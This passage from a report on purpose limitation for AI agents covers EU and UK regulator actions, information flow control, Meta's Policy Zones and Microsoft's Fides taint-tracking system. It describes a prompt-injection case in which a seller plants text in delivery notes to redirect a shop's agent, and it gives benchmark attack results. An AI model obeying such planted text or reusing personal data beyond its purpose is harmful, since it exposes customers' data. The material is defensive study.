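The Court's better-known judgment against Meta, in case C-252/21, concerned an order by Germany's competition authority. The order forbade Meta to combine Facebook users' data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites unless the users agreed. In July 2023 the Court held that a competition authority may take breaches of the GDPR into account, and it rejected most of the legal grounds Meta offered for combining the data without consent. Meta later dropped its appeal in Germany. Although purpose limitation didn't decide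 the case, the German order restricts data flow by preventing data from one service from reaching a profile on another until the user agrees.

Some larger GDPR fines cover several breaches, including breaches of purpose limitation. In 2022 Italy's authority fined Clearview AI €20 million for building a face recognition service from photographs that people had put online for other reasons. The authority found a breach of purpose limitation, but it also found that Clearview had no legal ground for processing the data, which would have been enough to make the service unlawful. Such a fine is weak evidence of how the authority would treat an organisation that holds data lawfully and then reuses it, as the shop does.

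### What the orders made companies build

These remedies mostly consist of payments, bans, deletion, notices and consent. Several need software to work. Twitter has to separate security phone numbers from others, Amazon has to keep deleted recordings out of product development, and Meta has to keep data from different services apart. Each time, the authority specified the result and let the company choose the mechanism. None of these provisions requires the company to label data with its purpose and check the label before each use.

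The Twitter order's privacy programme regulates the company's internal workings more closely than a bare prohibition would. Twitter must assess the risks to personal data, including unauthorised use, at least once a year and design safeguards against them. It must also write a review before each risky launch, which might well have caught the advertising feature. But a review examines a product as its designers describe it, and an agent may be one general loop that the reviewer approves once and that then uses data in thousands of ways. The order's limits on employee access don't control what employees do with data they are allowed to see.

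Regulators have some reason to let the company choose the mechanism. A regulator that prescribed a technique in 2022 would have fixed it for the life of the order, and the company's engineers know their systems better than the regulator does. But leaving the choice open makes it harder for an outsider to verify compliance. Meta has built its own software to enforce purpose restrictions inside its systems, which shows that a company can go beyond what these orders spell out.

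### Ireland's commitments on training from private messages

For AI agents, regulators have so far published guidance and negotiated commitments. Guidance sets out how a regulator interprets the law. Ignoring it is not itself a breach, so the regulator must still prove that the organisation broke the law. A commitment is a company's promise to the regulator. In a formal decision, by contrast, the regulator finds a breach and can impose a fine, and the organisation can appeal.

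The most important commitments date from 4 December 2026 and were made to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads GDPR supervision of many of the large technology companies because they have their European headquarters in Ireland. The *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) says that several companies had planned to extract data from private messages when users connected an agent or a similar tool to their email or messaging accounts, and to train AI models on it. After what it calls extensive engagement, the commission obtained clear commitments that this will not happen. It didn't name the companies.

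Somebody who connects an agent to her mailbox wants help with her mail, but training a model on those messages serves the company's product development. The people who wrote to her are even further from having agreed to that use, and the commission stresses that they probably don't know she uses an agent. In the shop example, the agent's supplier would be keeping every customer's complaint to train its next model.

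The commission calls such training a serious intrusion into private life that does not comply with the GDPR, but it cites no article and doesn't present the training as a purpose limitation problem, though it looks like a clear one. The same conclusion could rest on the lack of a legal ground or on failure to inform the correspondents. A company would therefore learn little from the statement about whether some other reuse of mailbox data, such as measuring how well the agent performs, was lawful.

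The commitments on sensitive data, such as health records, are weaker. Several companies have agreed not to train on it, but the commission says discussions continue, and it has not ruled out training that fully complies with the GDPR. It promises to monitor the use of both kinds of data, and it threatens further action on private messages if necessary. That threat is somewhat credible because in 2024, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2024*, X agreed to suspend the use of personal data to train its Grok model after the commission took it to Ireland's High Court.

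Negotiation has an advantage here because the companies dropped their plans before using the data. A fine would have come years later, and it's hard to remove the influence of particular messages from a model already trained on them. But a private negotiation produces no findings of fact and no reasoning that a court could review, and outsiders cannot check whether an unnamed company has done what it promised.

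The commitments also cover what companies do with data after the agent has finished with it. If an agent read a message and drafted a reply, a monitor on its tool calls would detect no violation, because the message would enter the training set later, from the company's stored records. To enforce such a commitment in software, the company would have to keep the restriction attached to the message after it leaves the agent, in every system that prepares training data.

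The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, covers the commission's wider supervision of AI. According to the report, the commission engaged with companies about roughly 180 AI products and services, including agents, between 2021 and 2025, and most of these engagements ended in recommendations. The report describes this supervision as voluntary and distinct from formal inquiries. The commission aims to change a product's design before the company starts to process people's data.

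That report has chapters on matters such as transparency, legal grounds and data minimisation, but none on purpose limitation. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, writes that transparency came up in 72% of the supervision function's decisions. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate, such as keeping fraudsters from learning how a detection system worked. The commission replied that explaining things afterwards doesn't excuse a failure to inform people beforehand. An organisation can hardly tell people in advance about a use that its agent will come up with during a run, so it has to either rule such uses out or stop the agent and inform people first. Woollacott adds that the commission expects more cases involving agents.

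### Spain's limits on memory and combined powers

Spain's AEPD has published the most detailed technical advice. Its February 2026 guidance covers organisations that use agents to process personal data. It expressly excludes model development, even when a company trains models on data from agents, so it complements the Irish commission's position without covering the practice that the commission stopped.

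The AEPD wants an agent's memory to at least keep different processing activities separate. If a user provides a password for one purpose, the agent shouldn't be able to find it when a task with another purpose needs a password. Depending on the activity, the separation can range from physically separate stores to a catalogue that filters searches. The AEPD also recommends letting users or operators switch off long-term memory for risky subtasks, which it distinguishes from prompting the model to ignore what it has stored. In the shop, a marketing task that can't open the support memory can't find the note about the late parcel, regardless of the model's output.

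When one language model serves several activities, its log can collect prompts from all of them, and the AEPD warns that somebody may then use the log for another purpose, such as adjusting the model. It advises that shared components store almost nothing about content and that each activity keep its own detailed log under the organisation's control. The shop could still investigate a wrongly sent email, but the model's supplier would hold no record that mixes complaints with marketing.

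The guidance also discusses a security guideline called the Rule of 2, which began as advice about web browsers. In the version for agents, there are three powers that an agent should not combine:

1. It processes input that nobody has vetted, such as incoming email.
2. It can reach sensitive information.
3. It can act automatically, for instance by sending a message or changing its own memory.

The AEPD says nobody should allow an agent to combine unvetted input, access to sensitive information and the ability to take actions that have an effect without supervision. An agent that answers any incoming email, reads everything on the user's systems and sends replies unaided has all three. An agent with any two may be manageable under conditions. For example, if it reads unvetted input and can reach sensitive information, a human has to supervise any action that has an effect.

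The shop's agent fails this test when it handles a late parcel, because it reads the marketplace seller's delivery notes, has the customer's address and sends email on its own. If a human had to approve each message and each addition to a mailing list, the text the seller planted would be much less likely to work. The shop could instead keep the notes from any agent that has customer data.

However, the rule permits the discount email if the note in memory is accurate and nobody has tampered with it. The employee's request is genuine, and the rule lets an agent combine sensitive information with automatic action as long as the information is secure and trustworthy. It does not require checking what the customer gave her address for. The AEPD itself calls the rule a minimum focused on cybersecurity, and says data protection requires more, such as minimisation and accurate data.

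Some of the further measures come close to information flow control. The AEPD suggests attaching metadata to files or individual fields, including the conditions under which the organisation may use them. It recommends keeping records of data lineage, which show where data came from, who changed it, and the purpose and legal ground for each use. It also suggests filtering data between an agent's steps and restricting the values the agent can put into a tool call.

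For example, an agent that checks an email's grammar doesn't need the recipient's name, while the step that sends the email needs the name but has no reason to analyse the text. An organisation could enforce these divisions by giving each step only the fields it needs. The AEPD describes its guidance as an introductory study, and it doesn't explain how a restriction would still apply after a model has read and paraphrased the labelled data.

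### Britain's more open questions

Britain's ICO is less specific about mechanisms in its January 2026 report. It expects organisations to take technical and governance measures so that agents use information as people would reasonably expect, but says it is unclear which future techniques could keep processing appropriate while letting agents achieve their goals. It suggests masking personal details and having the agent ask a human before it opens personal information.

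The organisations and experts the ICO consulted disagreed about how much information an agent should have access to. Many wanted users or organisations to choose in advance what it may access for a specific purpose, and some would widen that access once the agent had proved reliable. Others preferred to give it more from the start, because context helps it perform better and personalise its results. The first approach fits purpose limitation better. But reliability is a poor reason to widen access, because an agent may send a hundred discount emails without error and still use every address for the wrong purpose.

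The ICO also notes that several specialised agents may be more accurate than one general agent, but that the added complexity can make it harder to see what data the system uses and where it makes decisions. It doubts that organisations will be able to monitor growing numbers of agents effectively, and thinks they may have to use other agents as supervisors. The shop's separate support and marketing agents therefore still need a controlled boundary between them. If they can send each other free text, the shop has two logs to search instead of one, and the customer's address can still end up in the wrong place.

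### Whether purpose limits belong in system design

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have published a decision that penalises an organisation because its AI agent reused personal data for another purpose. The Irish commitments come nearest, but they concern the companies' own training plans and involved no finding against anyone. Existing law can still cover reuse by an agent. The Belgian authority would have had the same case against the mayor if he had told an agent to write to everybody in his inbox. There may be no decisions yet because agents that handle large amounts of personal data are recent and investigations take years.

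The GDPR obliges organisations to build data protection into their systems, both when they choose the means of processing and during the processing itself. The AEPD applies this duty to every stage of an agent's work and concludes that an agent must be designed to use data "exclusively for the stated purpose". An organisation would therefore have to consider purpose when it selects an agent and sets up its memory, tools and permissions, and could not rely on a clause in its privacy notice alone.

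Twitter's practice went on for more than five years and affected over 140 million people before the company disclosed it. Digi's forgotten database came to light because the hacker who found it happened to be honest. In both cases the penalty came long after the misuse, and neither company had software that would have stopped it. An agent could make the same kind of mistake across a whole customer base in an afternoon, without any manager deciding to.

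Enforcement needs records, and the records are personal data too. To prove that an address never reached the marketing tool, the shop has to record where it did go. The AEPD accepts that logs can protect people by making abuse traceable, but warns that they can also become intensive surveillance of the people who use the system. Logging labels and destinations instead of the addresses themselves would reduce this risk, since an auditor often needs to know only that a support address went to the reply tool.

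The duty to design for data protection also takes account of the state of the art, the cost of the measures and the risk to people, so a small shop doesn't have to build whatever a research laboratory can demonstrate. A regulator could reasonably expect the shop to have separate memories and a restricted list of tools already, because they are cheap enough. Whether the regulator could also expect the shop to track an address through everything a model writes depends on how well such tracking works and how much useful work it blocks.

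## Attaching purposes to data: information flow control and Meta's Policy Zones

Computer scientists worked out how to track data through a program decades before they applied the idea to purposes. Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* set out rules for labelling data and whatever a program computes from it. Meta's Policy Zones system now uses this approach to enforce purpose limitation in ordinary software. Data is easier to track through such software than through an AI agent because programmers write the software in advance.

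### Labels and how they combine

Denning gives a label to every object that can hold information, such as a file or a variable. The flow relation $A \to B$ means that information labelled $A$ may move into an object labelled $B$. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that the relation doesn't permit. The right to read information is therefore separate from the right to pass it on.

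When a program computes a value from $a$ and $b$, the new value gets the join of their labels, $A \sqcup B$, which is the least restrictive label that both $A$ and $B$ may flow into.

Denning argues that the flow relation must meet certain requirements. If a program may copy $a$ to $b$ and then $b$ to $c$, forbidding it to copy $a$ directly to $c$ is pointless. If $a$ and $b$ may each flow into $c$ separately, a value computed from both may flow there as well. Given a finite number of labels, including one that may flow anywhere, requirements like these make the labels a lattice, which is a partially ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound (the join) and a greatest lower bound. Software can then check each operation on its own, because a series of permitted operations can't produce a forbidden flow.

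Military classifications form a simple lattice, a line from unclassified to top secret. Purposes don't form a line, since support is neither above nor below sales. For such cases Denning describes a system of medical, financial and criminal records, where a mixture of medical and financial information may only enter an object marked for both. Purpose limitation can use the same structure turned upside down. Each label is the set of purposes for which people may use the data, and data may flow to a destination only if the destination allows no purpose that the source forbids:

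$$A \to B \iff B \subseteq A \qquad\text{and}\qquad A \sqcup B = A \cap B$$

The join is now an intersection, containing only the purposes that both sources allow.

Suppose the shop may use its order records for support and sales, but its complaints only for support. An employee joins the two tables to list each complaint beside what the customer bought. The label of the list is the intersection of {support, sales} and {support}, which is {support}. Support staff may use the list to answer complaints, but the sales team may not use it to decide who gets an offer, even though half its columns came from order records. The sales team can still use the original order records, whose label hasn't changed. Other combinations work the same way:

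| First source allows | Second source allows | Combined data allows |
|---|---|---|
| support, sales | support | support |
| support, sales | sales, research | sales |
| support | research | nothing |

As the last row shows, combining two usable datasets can produce one that nobody may use at all.

### Information that moves without a copy

A program that copies a customer's address into an email creates an explicit flow. In an implicit flow, people can infer information from which action the program took. In Denning's example, $b$ starts at a nonzero value, and the program sets it to zero if $a$ is zero. Anyone who can read $b$ afterwards knows whether $a$ was zero, even if the program didn't change $b$. In the shop, a script might add customers to a voucher list only if they have complained. The list contains no text from any complaint, but anyone who reads it learns who complained.

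Software that updates a label only when a value changes will miss some of these flows. Denning demonstrates this with a short program devised by Fenton. In it, $a$ is a restricted value that is either true or false, while $b$ and $c$ both start as false with no restrictions:

1. If $a$ is false, set $c$ to true.
2. If $c$ is false, set $b$ to true.

If $a$ is true, the program skips the first step, so $c$ stays false and unrestricted. The second step then makes $b$ true, and $b$ stays unrestricted because it depends only on $c$. If $a$ is false, the first step makes $c$ true and gives it the label of $a$. The program then skips the second step, so $b$ stays false and unrestricted. Either way, $b$ ends up equal to $a$ without $a$'s label.

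Denning's solution is to analyse the program before it runs. A compiler can analyse both branches of a conditional, so it can find every variable that either might change and add instructions that raise those variables' labels whichever branch runs. A monitor that records only the actions taken in one run can't do this.

A cruder method gives the whole running program one fixed label. The program may read only data whose label can flow into its own, and write only to places that its own label can flow into. These two rules cover every flow through the program, explicit or implicit. But they also restrict output that doesn't depend on the restricted input.

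Noninterference is a precise definition of what these methods are trying to achieve. *Stack-based Access Control and Secure Information Flow* credits it to Goguen and Meseguer (1982). Take two starting states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that differ only in data that a certain observer shouldn't learn about. If $P(s)$ is the state after program $P$ has run, noninterference requires

$$s_1 =_L s_2 \implies P(s_1) =_L P(s_2)$$

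where $=_L$ means "looks the same to the observer". In the shop, if somebody rewrote every complaint and left all other data alone, everything that the sales team can see would have to stay the same. This covers implicit flows as well as explicit ones, because it compares results and ignores how the information got there.

In *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) describe this kind of end-to-end guarantee by what an attacker could infer from a system's output. They note that access control and encryption don't directly provide it. According to *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, a compiler can prove from a program's text that its non-confidential results don't depend on confidential input. A log of one run isn't enough to prove this, because the definition involves comparing two runs.

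### Declassification and label creep

Strict noninterference would rule out a lot of ordinary work. The shop's monthly count of late parcels depends on every complaint, so the count would have to stay with the support team. Declassification allows for such cases by removing or loosening a label with authorisation. For example, the shop could remove the support-only label from any count covering at least 100 customers. Software can apply that rule reliably, but somebody has to judge whether a count of 100 customers reveals too much about any of them.

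Without declassification, labels can only become more restrictive as data combines, because an intersection contains only the purposes that every source allows. A report that looks up a single support-only field becomes support-only, and so does everything computed from the report. Restrictive labels can build up this way until they block useful work, a problem called label creep. Labelling columns instead of whole tables slows label creep, but then people have many more labels to assign and maintain.

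### Purposes in databases

Database researchers labeled data with purposes well before Meta did. In *Hippocratic Databases*, Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2002) proposed storing with each record the purposes its subject had agreed to, and tagging each query with a purpose. In their example of an online bookseller, Alice allows her data to be used only for her purchase, while Bob also allows his to be used for recommendations. A query tagged "recommendations" therefore returns Bob's books but not Alice's.

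The bookseller also has a dishonest customer service employee, Mallory. He can't get credit card numbers by tagging a query "purchase", because only the charging application may read them for that purpose. But a purpose tag is only a claim about how someone will use the data, so the checks don't stop him from collecting every customer's email address, which customer service needs to answer questions about orders. To catch this, Agrawal and colleagues would rely on a detector that compares his queries with the usual pattern, such as fewer than 1,000 records a day.

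Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, tried to make that claim harder to fake by checking it against the user's role as well as the data. Purposes form a tree, with general ones such as marketing above specific ones such as marketing by third parties. Permission for a purpose also covers the purposes below it, while a prohibition covers those above and below it and overrides any permission. If a customer forbids third-party marketing, a request to use her data for "marketing" also fails, because that might include third parties.

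*Data Guard* (Tran, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2025) describes a purpose-based system of this kind at LinkedIn. Each production job runs under a service account to which LinkedIn has assigned a purpose, so employees don't state a purpose for each query. When a job queries a table, Data Guard returns a view of the table for that purpose, with some entries blanked out. If a member has allowed LinkedIn to use her employer's name for job recommendations but not for advertising, a query for job recommendations returns the name, while a query for advertising returns an empty cell.

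LinkedIn protects more than 20,000 table accesses a day in this way, covering over 50 purposes. To avoid looking up more than a billion members' settings in a huge table each time, it stores each consent as a compressed list of member numbers. A list of 200 million members takes about 134 megabytes, which fits in memory. In case studies of some critical applications, the masking, which checks every read, added a modest 13.2% to processor time on average.

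Data Guard labels can also describe parts of a table, down to an item in a list within a single cell. But the teams that produce data assign the labels, so controlling what a job reads isn't enough to control where its results go. If an advertising job writes its results to a new table, that table's protection depends on its producer labelling it correctly.

### Why checks at single points failed at Meta

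Before Policy Zones, Meta enforced purpose limits with what it calls point checking. Programmers wrote conditions into the code that handled the data, or administrators kept a list of who could open each dataset. The conditions needed frequent audits because later code changes might make them ineffective. The lists required a separate dataset for each purpose, which was burdensome because shared code often processed data for several purposes.

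Neither method followed the data, so when a job read one dataset and wrote its output to another, someone had to make sure the second had the right restrictions too. Meta tried to make this easier with data lineage, a map of which datasets feed which others, drawn from code analysis and logs. The map showed where restrictions were needed, but it didn't detect bad transfers in real time, and engineers still had to audit many datasets individually. Meta found that this approach could work on a small scale but not for requirements that crossed dozens of its systems.

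Policy Zones gives data an annotation that identifies what kind of data it is. Separate flow rules set the purposes allowed for data with that annotation. An early version combined the kind of data and the rules in one complicated annotation. When data subject to several requirements was combined, the annotations conflicted in ways that engineers found hard to resolve. With the two separated, the team responsible for one requirement can change its rules without relabelling the data or affecting anyone else's rules.

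### A web request, step by step

Meta explains the system with bananas. Its imaginary rule is that people may use banana data to make smoothies and fruit baskets, but not banana bread. An engineer has already annotated the banana database. A web request then arrives that uses the database:

1. The request loads banana data. Policy Zones flags a violation, because it doesn't know what the request intends to do with the data.
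2. The engineer gives the request the banana annotation, which creates a zone around it.
3. Policy Zones checks the flows from the request as it runs, and flags two logs that it writes to.
4. The engineer annotates the first log as banana data, and changes the code so that no banana data goes into the second.
5. With no violations left, the engineer switches the zone from logging to enforcement. If a colleague later adds code that writes to somewhere outside the zone, Policy Zones blocks the write.

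A zone can also cover part of a request. If a function that makes bananas returns its result to a function that makes smoothies, the engineer can put the zone around the smoothie function and everything it calls, directly or indirectly.

Policy Zones checks every flow out of a zone, so it doesn't have to determine whether a particular value contains banana data. In this respect a zone resembles Denning's running program with a single label. Checking every flow probably also catches many implicit flows, because a decision made inside the zone can affect the outside only through a write that Policy Zones checks. But it also flags harmless writes, so a smoothie request that records only how long it took to run would still need attention.

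The engineer can remedy a flagged flow in three ways:

- If the flow is safe, because the destination uses the data for an allowed purpose, the engineer annotates the destination. The restriction then applies there as well.
- If the flow is unsafe, because the purpose is forbidden, the engineer blocks it, and the code can't process the data any further.
- If the restricted data isn't actually used or passed on, the engineer marks the flow as reclassified. The destination then doesn't need the annotation.

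In the shop, sending the customer's address to the courier's log would be a safe flow, as long as the log then carried the support-only annotation. Adding her address to the seller's promotional list would be unsafe. Recording that a request took two seconds would be a candidate for reclassification.

### An SQL query, step by step

Meta processes much of its data in a data warehouse, where scheduled jobs handle many rows at a time. Most of these jobs are written in SQL, a language in which a programmer describes the desired result and the computer works out how to produce it. Meta's post on the warehouse traces data about messages, such as when the app delivered them, but not their contents.

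The logging code that first records the data annotates it as MESSAGING_DATA. A daily query then counts how many messages each user sent, using the logged records, and writes the totals to a new table. Before the query runs, a parser extracts from its text which tables it reads, which table it writes to and how it transforms the data. An evaluation service then checks the flow. The new table needs the same annotation, because Meta requires restrictions on derived data to be at least as strict as those on its sources. Denning's flow relation imposes the same requirement.

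If the new table lacks the annotation, Policy Zones may add it automatically when the context makes the intention clear. Otherwise, the engineer gets an error message, an explanation written with the help of generative AI, and suggested fixes for the query.

If the flow passes, the evaluation service issues a cryptographically signed token, which the query presents when it opens the tables. The service that controls access to tables still does its ordinary checks. It used to receive requests to read table A and write table B with nothing connecting them, but the token now lets it verify that the read is part of a flow that satisfies the rules.

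The flow also has to pass a purpose check. The evaluation service collects the purpose limits on every table that the query reads, and compares each of them with the purpose for which the query will use the data. If any limit excludes that purpose, the flow is unsafe. In the notation used earlier, a query for purpose $p$ that reads tables with the allowed purposes $L_1,\dots,L_n$ may run only if

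$$p \in L_1 \cap L_2 \cap \dots \cap L_n$$

A support query could read both the shop's orders and its complaints, while a sales query that touched the complaints would fail. This test is much easier than the AUDIT algorithm's, which had to work out an optimal plan for a purpose. The software depends on somebody to supply accurate limits on the tables and an accurate purpose for the query, which it never infers itself.

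### Logging first, enforcing later

Blocking every undeclared flow on the first day would break much of Meta's production software, so engineers start a new requirement in logging mode, in which Policy Zones records violations without stopping them. A companion set of tools, Policy Zone Manager, helps them find the data the requirement covers and uses the lineage map to find everything derived from it. The tools can also simulate how a new annotation would affect existing jobs. Engineers can temporarily exempt the jobs that would fail and then work through the exemptions until none remain.

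Some requirements need hundreds or thousands of engineers, because each engineer has to examine the code or data that their own team owns. While a requirement is in logging mode, a forbidden use can continue until somebody fixes it. Once enforcement starts, Policy Zones denies any flow with an unresolved violation, including flows from code written after the work began. A regulator would therefore want to know how many of a company's requirements were still in logging mode, not only that it had adopted such a system.

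### Who may remove a restriction

Label creep was a practical problem for Meta. By default, even an incidental read of restricted data restricts every dataset derived from it. Reclassification, Meta's version of declassification, stops the annotation from spreading when the output no longer needs it. Each annotation has its own rules for when engineers may reclassify data. The grounds can include a transformation that protects privacy, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that results reveal little about any one person. They can also include the use of other privacy systems that Policy Zones doesn't recognise, or routine review by human experts.

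Meta also limits who can create an annotation, attach it to a dataset or remove it. Otherwise, a programmer could stop the error messages by removing the annotation.

Meta once tried to reduce the need for reclassification by using a more expressive policy language. The rules could describe most of the subtle cases directly, but engineers found it very difficult to understand why Policy Zones had blocked a flow. Meta replaced the language with plain labels that have no hierarchy, and moved the subtle cases into reclassification. That was probably sensible, since people tend to work around rules they can't understand. But some of the hardest decisions about purpose are now exceptions to the flow rules, so the system's strictness depends on the people and procedures that approve those exceptions.

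### Following data into model training

Policy Zones also covers AI model training. When a training job reads data, it takes on the data's annotation and passes it to everything it writes, including temporary tables and the finished model. The annotation remains if another job later retrains the model. Each job also has a model type, which describes its business purpose. In Meta's example, a spam filter is trained on data about messages, and its model type carries the MESSAGING_DATA annotation. Engineers can override the system's inferred annotations, so this process depends on human judgement too.

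Meta describes the same approach for its AI glasses, whose wearers can ask an assistant about what they see. Meta tracks the data from these conversations through its web servers, logs and warehouse to the training jobs. A job may start only if its purpose is permitted for every dataset it uses. A company that had promised Ireland's Data Protection Commission not to train on private messages could enforce that promise by annotating the messages to exclude training.

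The check applies to the job as a whole and doesn't inspect each row as the model reads it. It would therefore allow the job to use a private message that somebody had copied into a dataset without the right annotation. An annotation on a finished model also doesn't indicate which training data influenced a particular answer, so it can only restrict every use of the model, as if all the data had influenced all the answers.

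### Scale and evidence

Meta reports that Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets in its data warehouse and analyses tens of millions of data flows a day, from hundreds of thousands of different queries. A single flow may be subject to hundreds of policy requirements. Meta also reports trillions of checks an hour on whether users have consented to a particular use. The overhead of checking was at first too high for its busiest systems, and several redesigns made checking ten times more efficient.

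Unlike a laboratory prototype, these figures show that a large company can run information flow control on everyday work, but they don't show how well it works. All the evidence comes from Meta, which has fought regulators over how it combines data and has an interest in showing that its controls are good. Meta doesn't report how often the system misses forbidden flows or blocks legitimate ones, so it could check tens of millions of flows a day and still miss the few that matter most.

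Meta's engineers have been fairly open about their failures. In a conference talk, Marsala (2025), in *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*, named three approaches that looked sound and were quick to build but later required a redesign:

- Policies spread automatically from service to service, a design she calls "set it and forget it".
- A single policy covered every requirement about purposes.
- One central point ran the privacy checks for every data store, whoever was asking for the data.

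Meta's other accounts suggest why these approaches were tempting but disappointing. Spreading labels automatically saves work but can lead to label creep. The single policy probably ran into the same conflicts as the complicated annotations. A central check at the data store can identify which data a program requests, but not necessarily how the program will use them. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025), another talk by a Meta engineer, lists label creep, managing reclassification in practice, and translating privacy restrictions into code among the system's challenges.

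### Knowing what the data is

A flow rule can't protect data with the wrong label. Meta's latest post in the series gives the example of a field called "age", which might be a person's age or how long a computer should keep a temporary file. If the system mistakes the file's age for a person's, it restricts a harmless process. The opposite mistake leaves personal data unprotected, and every later check relies on the wrong label.

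Meta has far too many fields for people to label by hand. Fixed rules now classify about 85% of the cases that reach its system, usually in a few milliseconds. A language model handles the remaining 15% or so, which are new or ambiguous, using roughly 400 times the computing resources. It judges them from a summary of evidence such as where the field appears in the code, which team owns it and where its data comes from. When the model's decisions settle into a reliable pattern, engineers can turn it into a fixed rule. A person must approve any rule that could weaken the protection of sensitive data.

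The 85% figure counts every case the rules handle, whether or not they get it right. Meta warns that overall accuracy would also be misleading. If sensitive data is rare, a classifier can label almost everything as harmless and still be right most of the time, as one of Meta's own classifiers did. In another case, a broad new rule increased the number of fields classified automatically but missed more data in a sensitive category. Meta found the problem in a trial run on real traffic before the rule took effect.

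### What an agent would take away

Policy Zones shows that software can enforce purpose limits without inferring anyone's intentions. People decide in advance what each kind of data and each job is for, and software compares the two wherever data moves. In the shop, the customer's address would carry a support-only label from the complaint into the agent's memory, and a marketing job using the address for the discount email would fail the check.

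Meta's method relies on conditions that an agent may not meet, starting with the need for someone to give each job a purpose. LinkedIn can assign one to each service account because each production job does much the same thing every day, but an agent that answers complaints in the morning and writes advertisements in the afternoon has no single purpose. The shop could assign a purpose to each task instead, but it would then have to make sure that the person or system assigning it chose correctly. People would also have to approve exceptions, perhaps many times a day if every email drew on a mixture of labelled data.

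The other condition is that software can tell how data flows through the code. An SQL query names its inputs and outputs, so a parser can find them before the query runs. Meta has had more trouble with what it calls opaque jobs, which are written in general-purpose programming languages. It records what each job reads and matches that with what the job later writes. Where it still can't track the connections, it has gone back to storing and processing the data separately.

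A language model is more opaque than any of these jobs, because no parser can trace a tool call to the parts of the context window that led to it. When Meta can't track code, it falls back on keeping data for different purposes in separate places, much as the AEPD advises for agent memory.

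## Taint tracking in language-model agents

A language model's output may depend on anything in its context window, so the safe rule is to label each output with the combined labels of everything the model received before producing it. Suppose the shop's agent reads a complaint that only the support team may use, and then writes to the warehouse about pallets. Under this rule, only the support team may use the message about pallets.

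Meta's Policy Zones treats a training job in much the same way. The rule preserves every restriction, but an agent that reads widely soon has a context so restricted that it can do very little. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a Microsoft system that follows the rule but keeps restricted data out of the context where possible. Fides's design assumes that the user, the model and the tools can be trusted, but that an attacker can plant text in the data that tools fetch and can observe the effects of some tool calls.

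### Labels for trust and for readers

Fides gives each piece of data an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from a mixture is untrusted. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. If the model has read sources with the reader sets $R_1,\dots,R_n$, its output may go only to people who could have read all of them:

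$$R_{\text{output}} = R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_n$$

Microsoft applies this to the office example from earlier, in which Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered mail. Priya's email contains a preview of the sales figures, and its readers are {Alex, Priya}. Marco's email has the readers {Alex, Marco}. Once the agent has read both, the reply it writes to Marco has the label

$$\{\text{Alex},\text{Priya}\}\cap\{\text{Alex},\text{Marco}\}=\{\text{Alex}\}$$

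Marco isn't in that set, so the agent can't send the reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the reply's label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send it without asking.

The check depends only on what the agent has read, not on what it wrote. A reply that just thanked Marco for his message would have the same label as one that gave him the figures, and Alex would have to approve either.

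### The check before each tool call

Fides adds labels to the ordinary agent loop:

1. The planner, which is the software that assembles each prompt, keeps the conversation history and a label for it. The user's request normally starts out as trusted and public.
2. The planner sends the history to the model. Whatever the model returns, whether text or a proposed tool call, takes the label of the whole history.
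3. Before running a proposed call, a policy engine compares the labels on the call and its arguments with the policy for that tool. If they don't satisfy the policy, the tool doesn't run.
4. If the tool runs, its result takes the combined label of the call, the arguments and any stored data that the tool read.
5. The planner adds the result to the history, updates the history's label, and starts again.

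Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The trusted-action policy lets the agent take a consequential action only if no untrusted data could have influenced the decision. The permitted-flow policy lets the agent send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

The trusted-action policy stops the marketplace seller who plants text in delivery notes. The notes are untrusted, so once the agent has read them, its context is untrusted too, and the policy engine refuses the call that would add the customer to the promotional list. The engine is ordinary code, so it refuses the call even if the text has misled the model. But it would also refuse a refund later in the same run, even if the notes were harmless.

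### Hiding untrusted text in variables

To avoid that, Fides compares the label of each tool result with the label of the history before adding it. If the result is more restricted, Fides stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. It can do this for individual fields, so the model might receive the date of a delivery note but only a variable name in place of the seller's text.

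Suppose an employee asks the agent to forward the notes to the courier. The model calls the email tool with the name of the variable that holds them in place of the message, and Fides substitutes the text just before the tool runs. The decision to send the email is still trusted because the untrusted text never entered the model's context, even though the courier receives it. A policy can require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message body.

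This works for tasks that need the same tool calls whatever the data contains, which Costa and colleagues call data independent. Summarising the notes before forwarding them is also data independent, but a model has to read them. Fides has a separate model with no tools, called a quarantined model, read the notes and write the summary, which goes into another variable. This follows a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Text planted in the notes could spoil the summary but couldn't trigger a tool call.

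A request to "refund the customer if her parcel is lost" is harder, because the next step depends on what the notes contain. The planner can open the variable, but then the history takes on its label. Or it can ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, with software restricting the answer to those two options. One bit is too little to carry an instruction, so a policy may accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted sentence. Fides supports this by making the format part of the label. A seller could still turn a "no" into a "yes", so a shop would be unwise to pay out money based on that answer alone.

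### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, and 36 goals that an attacker might pursue by planting text. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o without label checks carried out 152 of the attacks. With the checks on, none succeeded against any design they tried. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against Fides, but Costa and colleagues inspected such cases and attributed them to blocked calls that the benchmark had scored as successes, actions that the policy allowed, and text changes that didn't affect the agent's actions.

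The checks also blocked legitimate work. These are the percentages of tasks that each design completed when nobody was attacking:

| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

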